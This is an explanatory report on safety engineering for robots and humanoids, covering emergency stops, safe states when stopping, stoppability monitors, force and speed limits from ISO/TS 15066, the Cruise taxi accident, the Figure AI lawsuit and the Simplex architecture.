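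Mobility mainly affects how easily people can reach the emergency stop. A fenced arm stays in one place, so its designer can put buttons at the gate and the control panel, but a robot that moves between rooms moves away from any fixed button.

The most serious problem is that a robot working unsupervised may have nobody to press the stop button. Somebody who watches twenty robots in turn sees each one for three minutes an hour. A robot vacuum cleaner has nobody watching it if the flat is empty or the household is asleep. That matters little if it bumps into a chair, but a lot if its battery catches fire.

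Danger is harder to recognise when a robot does many different tasks. OSHA notes that even industrial robots can make rare, unexpected movements while their programs are working as intended. But staff who see the same welding cycle all day will notice when it changes. When a humanoid takes a knife out of a drawer, an onlooker may not know whether it is about to slice bread or has misunderstood an instruction. If they press the button every time they are unsure, the robot will be little use, and they may soon stop pressing it.

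The same emergency stop button often provides less protection on a more capable robot, and making its circuit more reliable can't make up for that. Automatic safeguards must provide more of the protection. The button is still useful against hazards that those safeguards miss, as long as someone is near enough to press it and the robot does not try to prevent them.

### Humanoids without a red button

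Some humanoid makers have been slow to provide even a conventional emergency stop. Melonee Wise, then a senior executive at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told an industry conference in 2025 that the field lacked "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* (2025), a repost of a news article, quotes her as saying in 2024 that Tesla's Optimus had no easy stop, that many other humanoids had none at all, and that this was "against the safety standard".

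Wise's remarks are weak evidence about any particular robot on sale now, because they date from 2024 and 2025 and she was talking about her employer's competitors. But her 2025 remark covered the whole field, including her own company. Humanoid makers have since been working on common rules for industrial settings. In *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*, Rocket Drew of The Information reports that this work has exposed a rift among roboticists over how strict the rules should be.

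A rule that every humanoid must have an emergency stop button would still leave open where to put it. MiR puts buttons on its mobile robots, so the button is always where the robot is. To press a button on a humanoid, a person would have to step within range of its arms, or under it if it is about to fall. Ding and colleagues used a separate stop device wired to the cell's safety controller, which is safer to approach but only useful while the robot stays in the cell.

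A supervisor can carry a handheld button around, but people can mislay it, and a wireless one depends on a radio link that needs protection from interference and attackers. If the link fails, the robot can stop by itself. Ding and colleagues cut a humanoid robot's connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. ISO pointed out in 1996 that a disconnected handset creates another problem, because someone may grab it thinking that it works.

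When several robots share a room, designers also have to decide which of them a button stops. ISO calls this the button's *span of control*. In a fenced cell, it can be everything inside the fence. In a warehouse with thirty identical humanoids, a button that stops only one is useless to a bystander who can't tell which one. A button that stops all thirty avoids that problem but also halts robots that are on a ramp or carrying something heavy.

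## When stopping is itself dangerous

An emergency stop protects people only if the machine is less dangerous stopped than running, as most factory machinery is. A stop should put the robot in a *safe state*, in which it poses no unacceptable risk. For a fenced arm, this usually means standing still without power. As soon as the current fails, springs clamp the brakes on its joints and hold the arm in place for as long as the power is off.

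Such a machine is *fail-passive*, meaning it becomes safe when it loses power. This makes the designer's job much easier, because a cut cable, a blown fuse or a failed controller has the same harmless result as pressing the stop button.

Other machines become dangerous when they stop working. They must be able to "continue to perform a required function in the presence of faults or errors", as Schneider Electric's glossary puts it. Engineers call such machines *fail-operational*, and they are harder to build. A fail-passive machine with two controllers can stop if they disagree. A fail-operational machine must keep working, and two controllers may not be enough to identify which one is wrong, so designers often add a third and use the majority result.

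Many robots can't safely lose power but don't have to continue their task. They can use their remaining power and control to reach a *minimum risk condition*, the least dangerous condition available to them. A *fallback controller*, a routine that engineers prepare in advance, takes over from the normal controller and brings the robot there. For example, a driverless car with a fault might pull over.

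*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the usual definition of a "minimal risk condition" for driverless cars requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and the document that contains the definition explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

### A drone and a patient lift

A drone in flight has to keep working to stay safe. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to all six propellers in mid-air over a test range in Oregon, the first at 217 feet (66 metres) and the second, four minutes later, at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty lidar readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software shut the propellers down. Ignoring air resistance, an object that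 falls 66 metres hits the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 130 kilometres per hour. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that Amazon was testing a software upgrade and that investigators found no rain in the area that day, although Bloomberg had reported that rain interfered with the sensors.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found a similar error behind the 2019 crash of a test aircraft with eight lift motors. Strong vibration during an automatic landing triggered the system that senses the ground, and the autopilot slowed the rotors while they were still holding the aircraft up.

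A drone should shut down its rotors once it has landed, because spinning blades can injure anyone who approaches, but the same command is destructive in the air. The sensors that detect whether the drone has landed therefore need to be at least as reliable as the shutdown switch. According to the report's title, Amazon had removed the backup sensors.

A damaged drone's minimum risk condition is usually a controlled landing. VCPost's *Amazon Delivery Drone Activates Safety Feature After Hitting Overhead Cable* (2025) describes an MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, that caught a propeller on an internet cable and made an automatic emergency landing with only that propeller damaged. Even with a good landing routine, the risk depends on what is below the drone. It can land on a lawn, but landing on a busy road may be more dangerous than flying for another minute.

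If a robot loses power while lifting a patient from a bed into a chair, spring-loaded brakes can keep the patient from dropping, so in one respect the robot is fail-passive. But a frail person hanging in mid-air is not safe for long, particularly if they have trouble breathing. The robot still has to put them down, which takes power or a mechanical release that staff can work by hand.

The best place depends on the moment at which the stop comes:

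- While the patient's weight is still on the mattress, the robot can withdraw its arms.
- Just above the bed, it can lower the patient again.
- Near the chair, finishing the transfer is probably safer than going back.
- If something blocks the way in both directions, it has to hold still and call for help.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that physical actions are not "atomic". A computer can cancel a half-finished database entry as though it had never begun, but a robot can't do the same with a half-finished lift. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve an exit for each stage of a task, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan.

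A nurse shouldn't have to weigh the options before pressing the stop button, so the robot's software has to choose how to stop. Whether the stop is safe then depends on how accurately the robot estimates the patient's position.

### Why a walking robot can't simply freeze

Cutting the power also makes a humanoid in mid-stride more dangerous. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the chief technology officer of the safety-equipment firm FORT Robotics, argues that the resulting fall may be worse than whatever prompted the stop. The article's example is a 150-pound (68-kilogram) robot. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases roughly 500 joules, well over a thousand times the energy of the heaviest and fastest robot that ISO places in Class I. Most of that energy would go into the floor unless the robot fell on someone.

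Keeping the power on and locking the legs doesn't solve the problem, because the body still has momentum. A common simplified model treats a walking robot as a weight on top of a light leg. To come to rest, the robot must put its foot at the *capture point*, which lies ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

d = v × √(h / g)

where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With h at 0.9 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the distance is 15 centimetres. If the robot's weight is over its ankle, the front of its foot may just reach that far, so it could stop without another step. At 1 metre per second, the distance is 30 centimetres. A robot that froze with its weight over one ankle would tip forward over its toes.

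The outcome therefore depends on the phase of the step. A robot with both feet on the ground has a long base and can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues conclude that the separation distance between people and the robot must allow for a stop that comes while one foot is in the air, even if most stops would be shorter.

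They also point out that braking too hard can itself push the robot beyond what its balance software can correct. Stopping a fenced arm faster almost always protects people better, but for a humanoid this holds only up to a point. Beyond that point, a faster stop keeps the robot from walking into the person in front of it but risks making it fall on them. Speed is one of the four aspects of a mechanism's strength, but designers can't keep increasing it when the mechanism is a humanoid's stop.

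### The Siemens study of a Unitree G1

Ding and colleagues call the problem the *fail-passive gap*. In an August 2026 study, they tried to find exactly where in a humanoid's stop chain the standard methods fail. Their robot, a Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

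The certified safety controller sends its stop command by radio. A program on the robot's computer receives it and instructs the balance software to bring the robot to a standing stop. The safe state is standing upright with the motors on. If the balance software fails during the stop or afterwards, the robot can still fall, whereas a robot arm with its brakes on stays safe without power or computation.

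The team found two obstacles to rating the robot's half of the chain. The balance software is proprietary and its failure rate is unknown, and the robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware with no safety rating. Putting a standard industrial program on the robot simplified the connection between the two halves but left the robot's side uncertified.

The uncertified software also accounts for up to 1.0 of the roughly 1.1 seconds of the worst-case response time. A faster light curtain or radio could therefore save only about a tenth of a second, and the calculated separation distance depends mostly on measurements of that software.

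The best evidence that the robot can stop well comes from the twelve tests in which the team cut its connection by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the wired link or halting the safety controller. When the robot came to a balanced standstill, it took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds. The slowest of these stops took more than 1.1 seconds, which is expected because a disconnected robot receives no stop command and must wait for a timer to run out before stopping.

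Twelve successes are encouraging but can't establish a low failure rate. If the robot fell on one stop in five, it would still have about a 7% chance of completing twelve independent trials without falling. The results aren't broken down by the phase of the step. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, such as a person entering while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. They left the reliability and stopping-distance results for a follow-up study. Meanwhile, they recommend limiting the robot's speed to what it can recover from and physically protecting people in case it falls.

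### Predicting whether a stop will work

If a stop can succeed at one moment and fail at the next, it would help to know whether a stop would succeed now. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to estimate this continuously. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both studies, and both used a Unitree G1.

The quantity that the network estimates is a probability. Suppose the robot is in state x, which covers its position, posture and movement, and its fallback controller takes over. The *stoppability* of x is

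V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches the safe pose within a time limit, without breaking a safety condition on the way.

The safe pose is a stable stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. The safety conditions rule out falls, forbidden collisions and joints bent beyond their limits. Engineers choose a threshold, such as 95%, and count a state as safe if its stoppability is at least that high. Stoppability depends on both the robot and its fallback controller, so a better fallback controller makes more states safe.

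Measuring V(x) on a real robot would mean making it fall over and over again. Sun and colleagues used simulation instead:

1. The robot carries out its task, which is to take an object from a conveyor cart, walk to another place and release it. The researchers record its states along the way.
2. They load a recorded state into a simulator and trigger the fallback controller there. If the simulated robot reaches the safe pose, the state gets the label "safe". If it falls or hits something, the label is "unsafe".
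3. The network learns to predict the labels. Each label is a plain yes or no, but a network that learns from enough of them approximates the underlying probability.
4. The researchers find where the network makes its largest errors, take more samples there, and train it again.

Step 4 saves a good deal of simulation, because most states are safe by a wide margin and the network learns little from them. In one comparison, the refined method caught 87.9% of unsafe states after about 7,300 samples, while using a similar number of evenly spaced samples caught 78.3%. Even spacing needed about 12,600 samples to reach 89.2%.

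Once trained, the network can trigger the fallback controller before the robot enters a state from which it cannot stop safely. If the robot is already in such a state, Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery routine that first returns it to a safe one. For example, a robot with its hand inside a machine might withdraw the hand before stopping.

The danger in this task mostly came from the arms. The network's danger scores were low while the robot walked and rose sharply when it picked up or put down the object. In a typical unsafe state, the robot was standing still, and its upper body struck something as the fallback controller moved the arms to the safe pose. That controller had learned to balance but had no information about the conveyor. The phase of the step matters in principle, but a designer who looked only at walking would have missed most of the unsafe states here.

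On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor identified 94.1% of unsafe states and raised false alarms on 30.0% of safe ones. According to the paper's description of its method, the labels for real runs came from replaying the recorded states in the simulator. If so, the 94.1% measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator and would not reveal errors in the simulator's physics.

In simulation, the monitor normally caught 88.8% of unsafe states, but on a grippier floor it caught only 74.7%. Small slips of the feet usually absorb some of the robot's momentum. Without them, a hard stop tips the robot over the edge of its feet, a kind of fall that the network had not learned to predict. The grippier floor also made unsafe states more common, raising them from 30.5% to 36.8% of the total. Together, these changes raised the share of all states that were unsafe but that the monitor passed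 as safe from 3.4% to 9.3%. Replacing a smooth floor with rubber matting might weaken such a monitor, and the person laying the mats would have no reason to suspect it.

### Does 99% accuracy satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues write that their monitor can be set to recognise more than 99% of unsafe states, and that this satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. The figure comes from a simulation in which they varied how cautious the monitor was.

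| Setting | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.38% | 37.95% |
| | 98.44% | 21.44% |
| | 96.46% | 11.68% |
| | 94.05% | 6.42% |
| | 89.14% | 3.18% |
| Least cautious | 81.52% | 1.14% |

A monitor that checks a working robot continuously belongs on SIL 2's hourly scale, which allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. A miss rate of 0.62% seems to fit SIL 2 only on the scale for rarely used functions, which allows up to one failure in 100 calls. If the robot got into an unsafe state once an hour, the monitor would miss 6,200 of these events per million hours. To stay within the hourly limit, the robot could get into an unsafe state only about once every eight and a half months of nonstop running, but in the experiment the risk rose each time it picked something up or put it down.

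This calculation is only illustrative, because accuracy on sampled states can't be converted into a failure rate without more information. The robot passes through many nearly identical states in a second. A monitor that misses one of them may catch the next, or it may miss them all for the same reason. A miss does no harm unless a stop comes while the robot is in that state. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than in my example, and nobody has measured it.

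 Even on the more lenient scale, the 94.1% from the real robot would reach only SIL 1.

At the 99.38% setting, the monitor also flags 38% of safe states, so a robot that stopped at every warning would get little work done. Its owners would be tempted to loosen the setting or switch the monitor off.

A SIL also covers the computer, the network and the fallback controller, as well as detection. All of them have to work, and engineers have to show how each behaves when something in it breaks. Ding and colleagues, writing five months later, describe the same monitor more cautiously. They expect it to reduce the remaining risk, but say that a data-based method doesn't by itself provide an argument that could be certified. Their description fits the evidence better. The monitor is a useful extra layer, but its SIL is unknown.

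### Digit's falls, and why it now sits down

Agility Robotics has worked on the same problem with its humanoid, Digit, which carries loads in warehouses and factories. A Digit collapsed during a demonstration in Chicago. Jonathan Hurst, the company's co-founder, told Flaig in *‘It’s a major inflection point for humanity’* that a software bug had caused the safety system to report a false anomaly and shut off the robot's power. When Digit trips with its controls working, it puts out its arms to catch itself, but without power it can't.

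A false alarm on a fenced robot arm halts production for a few minutes. Safety engineers call a needless stop a "safe failure" and leave it out of the rate of dangerous failures. But if a humanoid responds to a false alarm by cutting its power, it can fall on somebody. Its safety system therefore has to catch real hazards and also avoid false alarms. Doing both is harder because making a detector more sensitive usually produces more false alarms.

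Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes another early weakness. The company added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost its connection to the controller. Engineers then added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before its power goes off. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the onboard controller's rating as PL d. Agility still didn't consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and has kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

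Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. Its sensors look for people, and the robot can steer around them, stop, or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. The headline's "fear" is a joke, but the movement has a sound mechanical reason. A standing robot must keep balancing, while one near the floor has less far to fall and rests on a wider base, so it can probably switch off its leg motors without toppling. This makes it close to fail-passive. Agility's chief executive tells McKinsey, in *Meet your robotic coworker*, that a humanoid near a person should "power off parts of it".

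The robot still needs its balance software while it kneels, and every second the movement takes adds 1.6 metres to the distance it must keep from a walking person. A kneeling robot can also block an aisle or trip someone, and one carrying 50 pounds, Digit 5's maximum, has to do something with the load. Kneeling in time depends on detecting the person, which Digit 5 does with AI software.

Most of the public evidence comes from the company. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but they worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how well Digit 5 will respond to people. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, expects the first deliveries in 2027, with a handheld stop device and off-board safety systems from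 FORT Robotics.

Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels. A robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright when its power fails, so choosing wheels removes the hazard at the design stage, the first of ISO's three steps, though the robot then can't climb stairs. A robot needs a more elaborate stop because it has legs, so a wheeled robot with an equally advanced AI model wouldn't need one.

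### The Cruise accident

FORT's technology chief argues in Machine Design that safety systems should use more information about the situation and choose between slowing, rerouting and stopping. His company sells such systems, but the humanoid and the patient lift support his argument. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the risk of this approach. A driverless Cruise taxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then made her injuries worse by carrying out a fallback manoeuvre. Koopman reconstructs the sequence from reports by investigators Cruise hired.

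| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking at once would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a halt with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, while the taxi is still moving |
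| 5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, makes the taxi begin to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped.

After 1.78 seconds the taxi was standing still, which was the best condition available. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again, to reach its "minimum risk condition" at the roadside. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact, but the software had lost track of the pedestrian, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A simpler taxi that could only stop and wait would have done her less harm.

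The investigators found no broken part and no software that departed from its design, though a mapping error helped to set the taxi moving. A higher performance level for the brakes or the computer would not have helped, because they carried out the software's commands. The fault was that the software misjudged the situation. Other taxis had the same fault, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

Koopman advises that after a collision, a driverless car should wait briefly for remote staff and shouldn't move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including underneath it. The staff that night connected within five seconds and could see and hear that the taxi had hit someone, so even a ten-second wait might have spared her the dragging. But waiting can block traffic, and stranded Cruise taxis had already drawn heavy criticism for doing so, which Koopman suspects influenced the decision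 to clear the road so quickly. Waiting could also be fatal if the car is on a level crossing with a train approaching. The car therefore has to judge whether to wait or move just after a crash, when its sensors may be blocked or damaged.

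## Limits on force, speed and distance from people

A fence can keep a factory arm away from people, but a humanoid in a kitchen has to work among them. Designers have two main ways to let people and robots share a space. *Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch people but keeps every contact too weak to injure them. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows the robot as somebody approaches and stops it before they can reach it. Both appear in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 standard for robot installations now includes the specification's content.

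### Slowing down as a person approaches

Speed and separation monitoring relies on the same kind of calculation used to position a light curtain, but the controller repeats it continuously with the robot's current speed. ISO calls the result the *protective separation distance* and allows it to vary as the robot works.

Suppose an arm takes 0.1 seconds to react to a person, and its brakes can then stop it from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds. During those 0.4 seconds, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 centimetres, and the arm moves 25 centimetres towards them. The arm must therefore start reacting when the two are 89 centimetres apart, plus the usual allowances for reach and measurement error. The distances for other speeds, with equally hard braking, are as follows.

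| Arm's speed | Person covers | Arm covers | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.49 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 1.92 m |

An arm that slows from 2 metres per second to 0.5 can let a person come about four times as close, then speed up again once they leave. Slowing down reduces production only slightly if people seldom come near. But in a crowded room the robot would hardly move, and a robot that helps patients dress can't keep its distance at all.

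The method also depends on detecting people every time. If the sensors miss somebody, the robot may hit them at full speed. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the contact limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out that contact remains possible even with careful planning, because people move unpredictably. Force limiting works whether or not the robot has detected anyone. A designer can combine the two methods, so that the arm moves fast when it is alone and, when someone is within reach, slowly enough that a collision would be harmless.

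### Struck or clamped

A moving robot arm can knock a worker's hand aside or trap it against a table. ISO calls the first *transient contact*, in which the body part can recoil, and the second *quasi-static contact*, in which the robot can clamp the body part against something else. Clamping is worse at the same force because the pressure lasts longer. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 permits at least twice the force it permits for sustained ones.

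The limits are based largely on the pain experiments at Mainz, as is the 50-newton limit for Class I robots. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits therefore mark where pain begins, so a robot that slightly exceeds one will probably cause pain or a bruise rather than a fracture.

The Mainz team applied only slow, steady pressure. Later studies, reported by the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021), tested pendulum impacts and pinching on over 100 people and used the data to calculate limits for each. Designers can learn little from these experiments about children or frail people. The ISO specification's bibliography lists a 1988 report on male military aviators as a source on body measurements.

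### How fast a robot may hit someone

A designer who knows the permitted force still needs to know how fast the robot may move. Zanella and colleagues derive the maximum speed from a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the flesh between them is a spring.

1. The robot hits the body part, and the spring begins to compress. The robot slows down while the body part speeds up.
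2. At the moment of greatest compression, both move at the same speed. The force on the flesh is then at its peak.
3. The energy of motion lost by that moment is ½μv², where v is the speed of the impact and μ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the robot's mass m₁ and the body part's mass m₂: μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂).
4. All of that energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k.

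Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed for a maximum force F:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO derived the same formula by assuming a completely inelastic collision, with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because nothing that happens after the peak can affect it.

The robot's mass in the formula is its *effective* mass at the point of contact. ISO estimates this by adding the mass of the load to half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, while one with 100 kilograms of moving parts and a 10-kilogram load has an effective mass of 60 kilograms.

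Suppose each arm hits a person in the chest, with illustrative values of 280 newtons for the permitted force of a brief blow, 25 newtons per millimetre for stiffness and 40 kilograms for effective body mass. For the lighter arm, μ is 10 × 40 ÷ 50 = 8 kilograms, and the permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 metres per second. For the heavier arm, μ is 24 kilograms and the permitted speed 0.36 metres per second.

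A person with their back to a wall can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass. The table combines this with the stricter force limit for sustained contact, which is 140 newtons here.

| Robot's effective mass | Person free to move | Person against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 60 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
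| 1,000 kg | 0.29 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

### What the formula implies for heavier and faster robots

A robot's mass has a limited effect on its permitted speed as long as the person can move away. Making the robot six times as heavy lowers the permitted speed only from 0.63 to 0.36 metres per second. The permitted speed never falls below 0.28 metres per second, however heavy the robot is, because beyond a certain point a heavier robot carries the person along with it.

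Being pushed along by a robot can be dangerous even if the initial impact is not. At its permitted speed, the 1,000-kilogram robot has about 41 joules of energy, and the person's chest absorbs only 1.6 joules at the peak of the impact. The robot keeps most of the rest and may push the person over or into a wall. The permitted speed for a person against a wall is a tenth of that for a person who is free to move, so a designer who expects people in narrow corridors should use the stricter column of the table.

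Speed has a more direct effect, because peak force is proportional to it. At 2 metres per second, the 10-kilogram arm would hit a free-standing person with a force of about 890 newtons, more than three times the limit. A humanoid with an effective mass of 60 kilograms that walked into someone at an unhurried 1 metre per second would exceed the limit by nearly as much.

The relevant speed is the robot's speed relative to the person. By this formula, someone who walks at 1.6 metres per second into a motionless 60-kilogram robot is hit with a force of about 1,240 newtons, and no speed limit on the robot can prevent it. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if a person runs into it while it is still.

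The formula's accuracy also depends on its inputs. A robot's effective mass changes with its posture, much as a swinging door is harder to stop near the hinge than at the handle. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which ISO's estimate was often too cautious, reducing productivity, but missed some hazards in certain postures. Designers therefore need to measure as well as calculate. COVR's 2021 test protocol, *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)*, describes how to check a robot that clamps part of a person's body against an obstacle.

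The claim that more capable robots need stronger safeguards holds up well for physical power. A heavier robot has to move more slowly near people. If its motors can drive it above a safe speed, people's safety depends on a speed limit that must not fail.

### Robots too weak to injure

Designers can avoid some of this dependence through inherently safe design, the first of ISO's three steps. They have several ways to make a collision milder:

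- *Low mass* reduces μ directly. Zanella and colleagues describe light links as a typical feature of robots built to work beside people.
- *Padding* reduces the stiffness k. A thick pad as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the 10-kilogram arm's permitted speed from 0.63 to 0.89 metres per second.
- *Soft joints* separate the arm from its motors. A motor that drives a joint through 100-to-1 gearing adds 10,000 times its own rotational inertia to the joint, so a light arm can hit like a heavy one. A spring between the gears and the arm yields on impact, and at first the person has to stop little more than the arm itself.
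- *Weak motors* limit what happens after the blow. The formula treats the robot as a coasting mass, whereas a real motor may keep pushing. If it can't press with more than 140 newtons, it can't hold someone against a wall with more than that, even if every sensor and program fails.

A software speed limit may need to reach PL d, but a force limit that comes from using a weak motor doesn't require a failure-rate calculation. The drawbacks are that a weaker motor can lift less and soft joints make an arm less precise.

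Inherently safe design also gives a reason to doubt that more capable robots need stronger safeguards. The contact formula includes force, mass, stiffness and speed, but not skill. A better AI model might enable a light, weak arm to fold shirts, sort post and play chess, but the arm could hit no harder than before. The old safeguards against being hit or crushed by it would therefore still be strong enough.

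### A gentle arm with a knife

An arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it is holding a knife or a hot pan. The force that a person can tolerate depends on the area over which it acts. If a pointed tool reduces the contact area to a tenth, the permitted force and speed also fall to a tenth. The 10-kilogram arm would have to slow from 63 centimetres per second to about 6. This calculation fails for a sharp blade, because flesh no longer behaves like a spring once it is cut.

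A robot can burn someone with a hot pan, or scald them by tipping a pot of boiling water, without exerting any force on them. Skill makes these accidents possible, because a robot that can lift a pot off the stove may carry it past a child several times a day.

Zanella and colleagues warn against assuming that such robots are safe by design whatever task they perform. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 reflects the same concern. Under it, engineers can validate an *application* as collaborative, meaning suitable for work alongside people, but not the robot on its own. If an arm passes with a foam gripper, engineers must assess it again when they fit a screwdriver instead.

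The objection therefore holds only for robots that are weak and can't get hold of anything dangerous. These robots don't need stronger safeguards when their software improves. A robot vacuum cleaner with an excellent AI model, for example, could still do no worse than bump into someone's ankles. But it is hard to keep dangerous objects away from a robot with hands in an ordinary kitchen. A force limit applies equally whether the robot is holding a bread knife or a spoon, so either the owner has to keep dangerous objects out of reach or the robot's software has to recognise what they are for.

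### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Humanoids are also difficult to make weak, because their legs have to carry their whole weight and catch them when they stumble. The fall of a 68-kilogram humanoid releases roughly 500 joules, about 300 times what the chest may absorb in the example above, and limiting the strength of its arms doesn't reduce that energy.

A dispute over how hard one humanoid can hit is now in court. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals in its hurry to bring a humanoid to market.

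Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the allegations in more detail. Gruendel says he found no formal safety procedures or risk assessments when he arrived. He says that in impact tests he ran in July 2025, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the steel door.

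He says that he urged the company to move staff away from the robots and tried to have an emergency stop added, and that managers cooperated at first but then largely gave up the effort. He also alleges that the company showed investors a fairly complete safety plan and later weakened it.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". As of 6 December 2026, no trial had tested the allegations, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Most of them concern the Figure 02, which the company retired in September 2026 (*F.02 Decommission*), so they are weak evidence about the robots it builds now.

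The force figures are hard to interpret without knowing the test speed, the shape of the striking surface and the body part Gruendel had in mind. If the spring model holds, the robot would have had to move at a twentieth of its test speed to stay at the pain threshold. Many fenced factory arms could also break a skull, so great strength isn't improper in itself. But if the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes it, the robot was strong enough to dent steel, and neither a force limit nor a separation monitor stopped the blow while an employee was standing next to the robot.

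## Software limits that override a learned controller

Weak motors protect people whatever the software commands, but a robot that does heavy work needs strong ones. It then needs some other protection against bad commands from its own AI model, and nobody can check in advance every command that a large neural network might issue. Text-based guardrails don't solve the problem because, as Feng and colleagues point out, they do not verify whether an action stays within physical limits. For example, "Put the box on the shelf" is harmless as text, but carrying it out could injure someone whose head is in the way.

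Engineers can instead put a separate, simpler component between the AI model and the motors. The model outputs a command, and the simpler component passes it on, corrects it or replaces it.

### The Simplex architecture

One such design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

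- The *high-performance controller* does the work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The *fallback controller* is simple enough to analyse and only has to keep the system safe.
- The *decision module* watches the system and switches to the fallback controller when the main one is about to cause trouble.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

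The system has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still succeed, since an aircraft that pulls up too late hits the ground. Designers therefore calculate the set of states from which the fallback can recover, and make the system switch before it leaves that set. If the fallback is weak or the calculation is too cautious, the set is small and the main controller is interrupted often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the set by letting a mobile robot choose among several fallback controllers. Their design kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when its main controller had been trained by imitation learning.

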